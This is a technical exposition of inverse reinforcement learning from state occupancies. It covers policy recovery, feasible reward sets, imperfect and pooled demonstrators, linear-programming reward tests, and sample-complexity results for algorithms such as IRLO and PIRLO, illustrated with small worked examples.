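Extra assumptions can make up for the missing equations. *ChoiceRank* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2016) estimates the probability of a click on each link of a website from how often users arrive at and leave each page. It assumes that every page has a fixed strength, and that users choose among the available links in proportion to the strengths of the pages they lead to. Under this assumption, the traffic counts are as informative about the strengths as the individual clicks would be. The counts still may not determine the strengths uniquely, so the method also adds a prior distribution over them. On English Wikipedia, with over two million pages, and on a Hungarian news site, the estimates closely matched the true click data.

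The recovered policy can be wrong if the assumption is false. In the two-state example, equal occupancies imply equal strengths, so under this model the agent would switch half the time. That would be wrong for an agent that always stays and for one that always switches, because their preferred next state depends on their current state.

### Actions with the same effect

If two actions in a state have the same transition probabilities, as in L, how a policy divides probability between them has no effect on the state occupancy. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) considers the extreme case where this is true of all actions in every state, so every policy has the same state occupancy. It concludes that, without further assumptions, a small difference between two state occupancies implies nothing about how close the policies are.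 Similar policies do have similar occupancies, although this guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* that countless combinations of joint forces can produce the same change of pose in a robotic hand. A video would show the change of pose but not the forces.

A record of successive states would resolve the two-state example, because a 1 followed by a 1 means "stay" and a 1 followed by a 2 means "switch", but in L it wouldn't help. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence between two agents' state-action occupancies equals the divergence between their occupancies of successive state pairs, plus a term for how differently the agents choose among actions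 that could have caused the same transition. If only one action could have caused each transition, that term is zero, and state pairs contain as much information as states and actions. Single-state occupancies generally don't, because they don't record which visit followed which.

### Where states are enough

In a tree there is only one way into each state, so a visit to a state also reveals where the agent came from. Suppose the agent starts at the root and each action a in node s leads to its own child node c_a. All the weight in the child comes from that one action, and the flow constraint for the child is η(c_a) = γ x(s, a). Dividing by the total over all the children gives

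π(a | s) = η(c_a) / Σ_b η(c_b).

If the two children of the root have occupancies of 0.063 and 0.027, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.063/0.09 = 0.7. The same division gives the action probabilities at any node the agent visits, but gives 0/0 at the others.

Text generation by a language model has this structure. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes it as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action appends one token (a word or part of a word). *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that full token-level imitation would match the occupancy of each pair of text-so-far and next token. As long as the text continues, each pair corresponds to exactly one next state, so the occupancy of states contains the same information. Neither occupancy determines how the model would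 continue a partial text it never produces.

*SequenceMatch* (2023) also treats language modelling as a walk through a tree. In its setup, a finished text stays in its final state forever, so its occupancy accumulates, and the learner has to multiply it by 1 − γ before comparing it with that of unfinished texts. The method also adds a backspace action that deletes the last token. The agent can then enter a state from its parent or return to it from one of its children, so the ratio formula no longer applies.

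A learner could turn any problem into a tree by treating the whole history, including actions, as the state. The occupancy vector would then have an entry for every possible history, which amounts to recording complete trajectories.

An exact tree isn't always necessary. The five-state example has loops at L, R and G, but the learner can account for them. The constraint for L gives x(S, a) = η(L)/9, and the one for G gives x(R, b) = η(G)/9. The noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 has occupancies of 0.1 in S, 0.564 in L, 0.0407 in R and 0.295 in G. The probability of a in S is therefore (0.564/9)/0.1 = 0.627, and the probability of b in R is (0.295/9)/0.0407 = 0.805. The learner recovers these true values without a record of any action. The degrees of freedom found by counting equations are all in L and G, where the choice of action has no consequences.

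### Pooled demonstrators

Data sets often combine the behaviour of many people. Suppose that a fraction λⱼ of the trips comes from a demonstrator with policy πⱼ and state-action occupancy xⱼ. (These λⱼ are unrelated to the λ that measures noise.) The pooled occupancy is the weighted average Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ. Each xⱼ satisfies the flow constraints and the constraints are linear, so the average satisfies them too. By Theorem 2, the average is therefore the occupancy of a single policy that depends only on the current state. Syed and colleagues state this as their Theorem 3. They used it to convert the output of earlier algorithms, a random choice among several policies, into one ordinary policy with the same return.

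The recovered policy may not be one that any demonstrator follows. If half the people in the two-state example always stay and half always switch, the pooled occupancy is ¼ for each state-action pair, the same as for someone who flips a coin at every step. Recording trips separately would quickly reveal the difference, because each person makes the same choice every time, while someone flipping a coin would make ten identical choices in a row on only about one trip in 500.

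The same result covers a single demonstrator whose choices depend on the past. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends it to any policy with memory, including one that changes while the agent is learning, by showing that a policy without memory can reproduce its occupancy. We therefore can't tell from an occupancy whether the demonstrator had a memory, or whether there was only one.

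RL Theory adds that the equivalent policy depends on the starting distribution. With the random start, the mixed group's equivalent policy switched half the time in both states. Suppose the same group always starts in state 1, with γ = 0.9. Only the people who switch ever reach state 2, so the equivalent policy always switches there. In state 1 it switches with probability 0.34, because the people who stay account for most of the time spent there. The group behaves the same way in both cases, but the policy that describes it from one start gives wrong predictions from another.

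Pooling also affects what the data imply about rewards. If all the demonstrators are start-optimal for the same reward, the pooled policy is start-optimal for it too, since its return is an average of equal maximum returns. Suppose instead that half the people in the five-state example go to L and half go through R to G. In S, the pooled policy takes each route with probability 1/2, which is start-optimal only if the two routes are worth the same. A learner that treats the two groups as one optimal demonstrator would therefore infer indifference, even if one group strongly prefers L and the other strongly prefers G.

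## Finding every reward that fits the occupancy

A state occupancy may not determine the policy behind it. It is still enough to find every reward under which that policy is start-optimal, provided that rewards depend only on the state and the learner knows the transition probabilities and the starting distribution. Write η_E for the demonstrator's occupancy, and call an occupancy achievable if some policy has it. Expected return is the inner product of reward and occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, so the demonstrator is start-optimal under exactly the rewards in

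{ r : r·η_E ≥ r·η for every achievable η }.

This is the feasible reward set in the start-optimal sense. The demonstrator's actions don't appear in it, so a learner who had also recorded them would get the same set. Amin and colleagues use the same fact when they write the loss from following the wrong policy as the inner product of the reward with the difference between two occupancies. They start the sum one step later, which doesn't change the inequalities.

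### The shape of the set

There are infinitely many achievable occupancies, but a finite number of inequalities is enough. The solutions of the flow constraints form a polytope, and summing over actions gives a polytope of state occupancies. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so a linear inequality that holds at every corner holds throughout the polytope. Each corner is the occupancy of a policy that picks a single action in each state.

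In the five-state example, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the occupancies of going to L, going through R to G, and going to R and staying. Comparing the demonstrator, who goes to L, with the other two gives

r_L ≥ r_R and 10r_L ≥ r_R + 9r_G.

For a geometric picture, draw the reward vector as an arrow from η_E. The demonstrator is start-optimal if the arrow makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from η_E to every other point of the polytope. The arrows that meet this condition form the normal cone at η_E. The size of the cone depends on where in the polytope the demonstrator sits:

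| Demonstrator's occupancy | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| At the corner for L | r_L ≥ r_R and 10r_L ≥ r_R + 9r_G |
| Halfway along the edge from L to G | r_L ≥ r_R and 10r_L = r_R + 9r_G |
| Inside the triangle | r_L = r_R = r_G |

Fewer rewards therefore fit a demonstrator who varies its behaviour, because if it is optimal it must be indifferent between all the things it does. The occupancy of the noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 lies inside the triangle. A learner who assumed this demonstrator was exactly optimal would conclude that L, R and G are equally good, even though the demonstrator's choices are enough to work out the difference between L and G.

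Rewards on the boundary of the cone allow ties. If 10r_L equals r_R + 9r_G, the demonstrator and an agent that goes to G are both start-optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that rewards in the interior of the feasible set (strictly, its relative interior) don't create unnecessary ties. Under such a reward, the best occupancies are exactly those in the polytope's smallest face (a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains the demonstrator's occupancy. If the demonstrator's occupancy is at a corner, an agent trained on such a reward will reproduce it.

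### Rewards and costs on actions

If the reward depends on the action, the same definition works with state-action occupancies, but state occupancies are no longer enough. In the earlier example with two states, a random start, and the actions "stay" and "switch", suppose the rewards of the two states differ by Δ and each switch reduces the reward by c.

Always staying is start-optimal if c ≥ 9Δ. An agent in the worse state could switch once, lose c, and then collect Δ more at every later step. The extra reward is worth 0.9Δ/(1 − 0.9) = 9Δ. Always switching is start-optimal only if switching earns a bonus of at least 0.47Δ. Otherwise an agent in the better state would gain by staying there for one extra step. Both policies have the state occupancy (½, ½), so we can't tell from this occupancy whether switching is penalized or rewarded.

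A learner who wrongly assumes that rewards depend only on the state also misjudges the rewards of the states. Under that assumption, an even split would be optimal only if the two states were equally good, because other policies can spend up to 95 per cent of the time in either one. The learner would therefore infer Δ = 0 from a demonstrator who prefers one state but doesn't switch because the penalty is too large.

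### Testing a candidate reward

With k actions in each of n states, there are kⁿ policies that choose one action per state, too many to compare one by one. A linear programme can instead find the largest value of r·η among all achievable occupancies, and the candidate reward r fits if the demonstrator's occupancy attains that maximum.

The dual of this programme provides a certificate. Look for a number v(s) for each state such that, for every state s and action a,

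v(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Multiply each inequality by the state-action occupancy x(s, a) of any policy and add them all up. By the flow constraints, the terms in v combine to give

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) ≥ r·η.

The left side is therefore an upper bound on the value of every policy. If it equals r·η_E, no policy can do better than the demonstrator. This test includes every reward for which the demonstrator is optimal, because the optimal value function satisfies the inequalities and makes the bound equal to the best achievable value.

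For the true reward in the example, the optimal values are v(L) = 10, v(G) = 11, v(R) = 9.9, v(U) = 9.9 and v(S) = 9. The ceiling is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which equals the demonstrator's inner product, so the reward passes. If r_G is raised to 1.2, the inequalities force v(G) to be at least 12, v(R) at least 10.8 and v(S) at least 9.72. The ceiling is then at least 0.972, while the demonstrator's inner product is still 0.9, so the reward fails.

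The conditions are linear in r as well as in v, so a computer can treat both as unknowns and search the whole feasible set. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) describes the set this way for rewards on state-action pairs. With 400 states and five actions, the description needs 2,000 inequalities and one equation, even though there are 5⁴⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

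### Optimal everywhere or only from the start

Lazzati and colleagues compare two definitions of the feasible set. Their "old" set, from earlier work, contains the rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal everywhere. Their new set requires only start-optimality. They study fixed-length tasks with a deterministic demonstrator and rewards that can depend on the state, action and time step, but the comparison works the same way in the discounted example. The new set always contains the old one, and the two are equal if the demonstrator visits every state.

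In the example, with r_R = 0 and r_L = 1 as before, the old set for the policy that is optimal in every state allows r_G from 1 to 1.11. The new set allows any r_G up to 1.11, including −1,000. The lower limit came from the policy's actions in R and U, which can't be determined from the occupancy.

Their Theorem 3.1 describes the new set in terms of actions, using all the policies that agree with the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits, whatever they do elsewhere. A reward belongs to the set if and only if, for every one of these policies, the demonstrator's action in each visited state is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then following that policy. In S, the other action is b, which leads to R. The value of R is 10r_R if the policy stays there and r_R + 9r_G if it moves on to G. Going to L has to be at least as good in both cases, which gives the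 same two inequalities as before.

The proof has two steps. First, Lazzati and colleagues use a standard identity for the gap between the best return and the demonstrator's. In discounted form, it is

J* − J(π_E) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ η_E(s) [V*(s) − Q*(s, π_E(s))],

where V*(s) is the best achievable value from s and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. No term in the sum is negative, so the gap is zero only if the demonstrator takes a best action in every state with positive occupancy. Mistakes elsewhere have weight zero. The second step replaces "acting optimally afterwards" with "following any policy that agrees with the demonstrator". If the demonstrator is start-optimal, one of those policies is optimal everywhere, so a condition that covers all of them covers the best continuation too.

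The learner therefore does not need the demonstrator's actions in unvisited states, but it must know the transition probabilities in those that some policy can reach, so that it can calculate how much reward other policies would earn.

### What the occupancy implies about missing states

The demonstrator visits neither R nor G, but both appear in the inequalities because visiting them must not give a higher return than the demonstrator's. Lowering the reward of an unvisited state doesn't change the demonstrator's return and can't increase any other policy's, so a reward function that fits the occupancy will still fit. Raising it might make a detour to that state better than the demonstrator's route. Occupancy from an optimal demonstrator can therefore set an upper bound on an unvisited state's reward, but never a lower bound.

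The upper limit also loosens with distance, so a demonstrator who ignores a distant state reveals almost nothing about its reward. In the example, going to G takes one step longer than going to L, so G can be worth at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as much per step as L (with r_R = 0). If the detour took ten extra steps without reward, the limit would be 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9, and with 50 extra steps it would be about 194.

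The reward in an unreachable state can take any value, whatever the rewards elsewhere, as Lazzati and colleagues note in their Appendix D.4. The transition probabilities out of that state don't matter either, so a learner who lacks data only from unreachable states can still recover the whole start-optimal set. In the example, r_U can take any value and the learner doesn't need to know where U leads, although the action in U did matter under the old definition.

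The reward of S is free for a different reason. Every policy spends 10 per cent of its discounted time in S, so r_S adds the same amount to every return. The learner may therefore find out nothing about a state's reward even when every policy visits that state.

### Completing a partial policy

For recorded trajectories, Amin and Singh used a different definition, in which a reward fits if at least one way of filling in the missing actions gives a policy that is optimal everywhere. If the data cover every state the demonstrator visits, this set is the same as the start-optimal set, apart from the upper and lower limits they place on rewards.

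If some completed policy is optimal everywhere, it is start-optimal. The demonstrator agrees with it in every visited state, so it has the same return and is therefore also start-optimal. Conversely, if the demonstrator is start-optimal under r, it takes a best action in every state it visits. A completed policy that keeps those actions and takes a best action under r in every other state is then optimal everywhere.

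Lazzati and colleagues state the same relationship as a corollary, in which the new set is the union of the old sets for all possible completions. This holds in the example, where the ranges for r_G in the earlier table of completions together cover everything up to 1.11.

The corollary requires its condition to hold for some completion, while Theorem 3.1 requires its condition to hold for all of them. Lazzati and colleagues explain that this is because the conditions cover different states. The corollary's condition covers the actions in every state, so the completion must fill in actions that are optimal for the reward in question. Theorem 3.1 covers only the actions in visited states, which must be optimal whatever actions are taken elsewhere.

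A learner might instead want rewards that make every completion optimal everywhere, so that they are right whatever the demonstrator would do in R and U. In the example, only rewards with r_L = r_R = r_G qualify. Lazzati and colleagues prove a related result for learners who don't know all the transition probabilities. If at least one state is missing from the data at every time step, the rewards guaranteed to belong to the old set are almost constant.

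The equivalence with Amin and Singh's set fails if the data omit a state that the demonstrator visits. Suppose a different demonstrator goes through R to G, but the recording stops after the first move. Since the action in R is missing, a reward fits if either staying in R or moving on to G is at least as good as L. With r_L = 0, the rewards r_R = 0, r_G = −1 fit because staying in R is as good as L, and the rewards r_R = −9, r_G = 1 fit because moving on to G is as good as L. Their average, r_R = −4.5, r_G = 0, doesn't fit because both plans are worse than L. A set described by linear inequalities always contains the average of any two of its members, so no linear programme of the kind above can describe the set of rewards that fit here.

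### Rewards that always fit

Occupancies add up to 1, so a reward of c in every state has an inner product of c with every policy's occupancy. Constant rewards therefore belong to every feasible set, and more data won't remove them. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm can't be required to recognise an agent with a constant reward. Such an agent can behave exactly like one with real preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised the constant reward would sometimes be wrong about the agent with preferences. Their definition of successful identification excludes constant rewards.

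They also distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is the freedom to shift or rescale all the rewards together, which they remove by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Experimental ambiguity remains when behaviour in one environment is consistent with several rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another. In the five-state example, a reward of 5 in S and 0 elsewhere makes every policy start-optimal, just as a constant reward does. In an environment where the agent could choose to remain in S, only the constant reward would still do so.

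One way to avoid uninformative rewards is to choose the reward in the feasible set that most favours the demonstrator over some poor policy. In their linear-programming paper, Kim and colleagues suggest using a policy that picks actions at random for this comparison. In the example, that policy has occupancies of 0.45 in L, 0.08 in R and 0.37 in G. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gap is widest when r_L = 1 and r_R = r_G = −1. This reward is far from constant and explains the trip to L, but it ranks G joint last even though G is the best state, because the feasible set has no lower limit on G's reward within that range.

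### Several imperfect demonstrators

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. In 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and their co-authors extended the feasible set to groups of demonstrators who need not be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a state-action occupancy d_k and a number ε_k, an upper bound on how far the inner product of d_k with the true reward falls short of the best achievable. A reward r fits if every demonstrator's shortfall under r is within its bound. The linear-programming test hardly changes. A single function v has to satisfy the same inequalities as before, and its ceiling can be at most r·d_k + ε_k for each k. Halving a reward would halve every shortfall, so Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

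Imperfect demonstrators can reveal more than perfect ones because they visit more states. The noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 has a shortfall of about 0.011 under the true reward. If the learner knows only that this shortfall is at most 0.02, and again fixes r_R = 0 and r_L = 1, then this demonstrator alone restricts r_G to between 1.07 and 1.13. The flawless demonstrator gave only an upper limit, 1.11. The noisy one also gives a lower limit because it spends 30 per cent of its time in G, so its shortfall would exceed 0.02 if r_G were below 1.07.

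The result depends on the bound being true. With a declared bound of 0.005, no value of r_G would pass in this example. Under Kim and colleagues' normalisation, constant rewards always pass, so the set would not be empty, but it would exclude the true reward.

Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set either shrinks or stays the same. It shrinks if and only if the new bound is smaller than the new demonstrator's largest shortfall under the rewards still in the set. Kim and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition. Let α be the weight that the new demonstrator puts on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let n be the number of pairs already visited. The set shrinks if the new bound is below α/n. The proof uses a reward that assigns 1/n to every pair already visited and zero to the rest. This reward fits all the earlier demonstrators perfectly, but the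 new one falls short by α/n, which exceeds the bound, so the reward is excluded.

Two theorems bound how badly the true optimal policy could perform under any reward that remains. The first bound is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies is close to the optimal occupancy d* and the average of the demonstrators' own bounds is also small.

The second theorem requires no demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but it has a coverage condition. Take any wrong reward r̃, meaning one under which d* falls short by more than δ. The condition asks for a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′, under which d* is optimal, with two properties:

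- Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ increases the return of d* by more than it increases the return of demonstrator k.
- Under r′, demonstrator k's shortfall is between ε_k − δ and ε_k.

Demonstrator k's shortfall under r̃ is then the sum of three parts: the shortfall of d* under r̃, which is more than δ; the difference from the first property, which is positive; and demonstrator k's shortfall under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ. The sum exceeds ε_k, so r̃ is ruled out. If every wrong reward meets the condition, d* falls short by at most δ under every remaining reward.

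This condition is demanding, and a learner can't check it without knowing d*. It requires the declared bounds to be nearly tight, so visiting many states isn't enough. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs.

Constant rewards still fit here too. Besides the comparison with a poor policy, Kim and colleagues propose a margin δ′ that makes every unvisited state-action pair look worse than the best choice. They prove that any other policy then falls short by at least δ′ times its weight on unvisited pairs, minus the smallest ε_k. Using this margin assumes that demonstrators had good reason to avoid the pairs they avoided. For the flawless demonstrator, with ε = 0, the route through R to G consists entirely of unvisited pairs, and its true shortfall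 is only 0.009. On that reward scale, any margin above 0.009 would exclude the true reward.

### Tests against a likelihood method

Kim and colleagues compare their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes noisy demonstrators and chooses the reward that makes the pooled records most likely. They prove that this approach can fail when poor demonstrators outnumber good ones. With two actions, one demonstrator who nearly always takes the better action, and enough others who always take the worse one, the most likely reward favours the worse action. The feasible set avoids this problem if the bounds are accurate, because adding poor demonstrators with loose bounds doesn't remove the tight constraint from the good one.

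The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and every ε_k was 0.1. The measure was the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
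| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first case, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. The second case is more informative, because no demonstrator in the group knows more than one portal. However, the agent starts in a random square, so every demonstrator has positive occupancy in every square. The gaps in these data are portals that a demonstrator never uses, and the experiment doesn't test states that no demonstrator visits.

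The second experiment comes closer to that. Kim and colleagues trained a scoring model, built on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. When trained on all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above one with at most one error 75 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent with a single demonstrator. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would achieve.

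No demonstrator could write a fully correct answer to a problem that needs two different tools, so such answers are unvisited states. The feasible-set inequalities put an upper bound on the reward of these answers but don't require that reward to be high. The model's preference for them therefore probably comes from how the neural network generalises between texts.

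## Estimating from a limited set of recorded trajectories

The feasible sets above were calculated from an exact occupancy. A real learner has N recordings of T states each, and the natural estimate replaces probabilities with frequencies:

η̂(s) = ((1 − γ)/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ 1[sₜⁱ = s],  t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

Here sₜⁱ is the state at time t in recording i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Counting state-action pairs in the same way gives an estimate of d(s, a). The estimate has a truncation error, because each recording has finite length, and a sampling error, because there are only N recordings.

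### Truncation and sampling error

The weights up to time T − 1 add up to 1 − γᵀ, so recordings of T steps miss a share γᵀ of the occupancy. With γ = 0.9, 50 steps miss 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. With γ = 0.99, they miss 61 per cent, and reducing that to 0.5 per cent takes about 530 steps. Collecting more recordings of the same length doesn't reduce this error.

*ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) rescales the estimates so that they sum to 1. This spreads the missing weight over the states in the proportions already seen, which works only if the rest of the trajectory resembles the beginning. If recordings of the flawless demonstrator stop after the first move, the raw estimates are 0.1 for S and 0.09 for L. Rescaling gives 0.53 and 0.47, but the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. Another option is to end each recording at random, with probability 1 − γ after each state. The last state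 is then an exact draw from η, so there is no truncation error, but each recording provides only one draw.

Each recording contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the estimate for a state, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the sampling error. With N recordings, the chance of an error above ε is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). With 100 recordings, the estimate is within 0.14 of its expected value at least 95 per cent of the time. That may be accurate enough for L, but not for a rare state, whose occupancy can be far below 0.14.

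A state that the demonstrator visits in 1 per cent of episodes has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being absent from 100 recordings. It takes 299 recordings to bring this chance below 5 per cent. If a state is absent from 100 recordings, the demonstrator could still be visiting it in up to 3 per cent of episodes (at 95 per cent confidence).

### Mistaking a missed state for an avoided one

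A learner that takes such a zero to mean that the demonstrator avoids the state can rule out the true reward. Suppose that action a in the five-state example leads from S to L with probability 0.99 and to a sixth state, J, with probability 0.01. J is absorbing and has a reward of 5. The demonstrator still takes a, so its occupancy is now 0.1 in S, 0.891 in L and 0.009 in J.

With the other rewards at their true values, r_L = 1, r_R = 0 and r_G = 1.1, taking a has an inner product of 0.891 + 0.009r_J, and going through R to G has an inner product of 0.891. The exact occupancy therefore correctly implies that r_J is at least 0.

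If none of 100 recordings includes a visit to J, the estimated occupancy is 0.1 in S and 0.9 in L (ignoring truncation). The estimate must earn at least as much reward as every alternative, which now includes the demonstrator's actual occupancy. This requires 0.9 ≥ 0.891 + 0.009r_J, so r_J is at most 1. That upper limit is false, and it replaces the correct lower limit that the actual occupancy gives.

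A learner who knows the transition probabilities can catch this mistake. No policy can take a in S without sometimes landing in J, so the estimate violates the flow constraints. The learner can do better by reading the action from the recordings and calculating the occupancy from the known transitions. If the demonstrator is deterministic, a single recording that shows a in S is then enough to recover J's occupancy of 0.009.

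### When the transition probabilities are unknown too

Often the learner also has to estimate the transitions, which requires records of which state followed which action, not just state frequencies. Lazzati and colleagues study this problem for tasks of H steps with a deterministic demonstrator. Their learner cannot collect more data and has only two sets of trajectories, one from the demonstrator and one from a behavioural policy, which may try other actions.

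They prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set in general if the data leave out part of the environment. The proof uses two environments that differ only in the effect of an action that never appears in the data. In the five-state example, action b might lead from S to R in the first environment and straight to G in the second. With r_R = 0 and r_L = 1, the start-optimal set allows r_G up to 1.11 in the first environment but only up to 1 in the second.

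Any number of recordings of the demonstrator has the same distribution in both environments. Since an estimate can't be close to two different sets at once, an algorithm that is usually right in one environment must usually be wrong in the other. The proof assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, so the missing transition probabilities alone are enough to cause the failure.

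### An inner and an outer set

Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set, which cannot be learned, with two sets that can. Both are defined using all transition models that match the true one wherever there are data and are arbitrary elsewhere. The inner ("sub-feasible") set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator start-optimal under all of these models, and the outer ("super-feasible") set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and they prove that no learnable sets could bound it more tightly.

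For the five-state example, set r_L = 1 and the rewards of S, R and U to 0. The table shows which values of r_G each set allows with unlimited data of each kind:

| Actions covered by the data | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|
| Only the demonstrator's, in S and L | at most 1 | any value |
| Both in S and L, but only a in R | at most 1.11 | any value |
| Both in S, L, R and G | at most 1.11 | at most 1.11 |

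In the first row, taking b in S might lead straight to G, so only rewards that make G no better than L are certain to fit. But b might instead lead to L, in which case any reward would fit, so the true value, 1.1, is undecided. In the second row, b in S is known to lead to R, so reaching G takes at least two steps and 1.1 is certain to fit. A value of 1.2 stays undecided until someone tries b in R.

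### IRLO and PIRLO

The algorithm IRLO estimates both sets as follows:

1. List every state, at each time step, that appears in the demonstrator's trajectories, and record the action taken there.
2. List every combination of state, action and time step in the behavioural data.
3. For each combination, estimate the transition probabilities by dividing the number of moves to each next state by the total number of moves.
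4. Compute the inner and outer sets as if these estimates were exact and everything unlisted were unknown.

The sets contain infinitely many rewards, so in practice the last step tests whether a given candidate reward belongs to them. The program works backwards from the final time step and calculates the highest and lowest value each action could have under the transition models that remain possible. The running time is proportional to H, to the number of actions and to the square of the number of states.

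With finite data, the estimated transition probabilities are slightly wrong, so IRLO's inner set may include rewards that don't fit and its outer set may exclude some that do. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, allows for this by considering every transition model within a certain distance of the estimate, with a smaller distance where there are more samples. It includes a reward in the inner set only if the demonstrator's action, under the least favourable model, is worth at least as much as each alternative under the most favourable one. It excludes a reward from the outer set only if the demonstrator's action, under the most favourable model, is worth less than some alternative under the least favourable one. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates.

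A user can therefore sort candidate rewards into those that fit, those that don't, and those they can't classify from the data. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of highway driving.

PIRLO does take some zeros at face value. It excludes any model in which the demonstrator's action leads to a state missing from the demonstrator's trajectories, which in the earlier example would rule out J. The guarantee therefore requires enough demonstrations to make such a miss unlikely. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

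ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the demonstrator is in any state at a given step. For ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this gives 299, the same number as in the calculation for a single rare state.

The behavioural data have to be larger, because they determine the transition probabilities. For an error of ε in the estimated sets, IRLO's bound is of order

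H³ Z ln(1/δ) (ln(1/δ) + S_max) / ε²,

plus a term like the previous one to make sure that no covered combination is missing. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the behavioural policy covers, and S_max is the largest number of states it can be in at any one step. PIRLO's bound adds

H⁶ ln(1/δ) (ln(1/δ) + S_max) / (ρ′ε²),

where ρ′ is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy reaches any of the demonstrator's combinations. With H = 50, Z = 500 and ρ′ = 0.01, the added term is 25,000 times IRLO's main term. These are upper bounds, and the paper has no lower bounds to compare them with, so the real cost of pessimism may be much smaller.

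ε here is an average error, weighted by how often the behavioural policy visits each combination. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for every reward entry requires more data, in proportion to one over the probability of the rarest combination. Lazzati and colleagues suggest treating combinations below some chosen probability as unknown. The bracket becomes wider, but the learner needs fewer trajectories.

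### Data from the demonstrator alone

Many applications have no behavioural data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in this case, every reward in the inner set gives the demonstrator's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same visited state and time step. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next state as the demonstrator's, and if it also had a higher immediate reward, the demonstrator would have been wrong not to take it.

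This excludes many ordinary explanations of behaviour. If a driver pays a toll to get home sooner, the natural explanation is that the driver accepts an immediate cost for a later benefit. But a learner with no data on where the free road leads can't be certain of any reward with this structure. It can be certain of a reward that gives 0 to the driver's actions and −1 to all others, but that reward only copies what the driver did.

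The problem goes away once the learner knows where the free road leads. If it leads somewhere different from the toll road, the inner set contains rewards under which paying the toll is worse at the time but still optimal overall. A few trips by other drivers could therefore provide information about the free road that the original driver's trips would not, however many were recorded.

### A different target under partial coverage

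Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, also work with pre-collected data but aim at a different target. They require the demonstrator to be optimal everywhere. Their target is a formula that generates all such rewards, which they call the reward mapping:

r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V′(s′) − A(s, a) · 1[the demonstrator never takes a in s].

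V and V′ are the values at the current and next time steps, and A(s, a) ≥ 0 is the amount by which an action falls short of the demonstrator's. Every choice of V and A gives a reward that fits the demonstrations. The formula resembles the identity for noisy demonstrators but has an extra free parameter for each action the demonstrator never takes.

The Reward Learning with Pessimism algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's actions by counting. It then applies the formula and subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer samples. With high probability, the penalty keeps the estimated reward from ever exceeding the true one for the same V and A, so an agent trained on it doesn't favor states just because they have little data.

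The guarantee covers only a chosen evaluation policy. Each state, action and time step has a ratio, which is the probability that the evaluation policy takes that action in that state at that time, divided by the same probability for the policy that collected the data. The sum of these ratios, divided by HS for S states, must be at most some finite number C*. In the five-state example, a learner with only the demonstrator's trajectories can evaluate the trip to L but not the trip through R, because dividing by a probability of zero makes C* infinite.

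When V and A can take any values, the required number of trajectories is of order H⁴S²C*/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H²SC* min(S, A)/ε², where A is now the number of actions. Both bounds scale as S² when there are at least as many actions as states. If all the data come from the demonstrator and the evaluation policy is the demonstrator's own, C* is 1 and one factor of H disappears.

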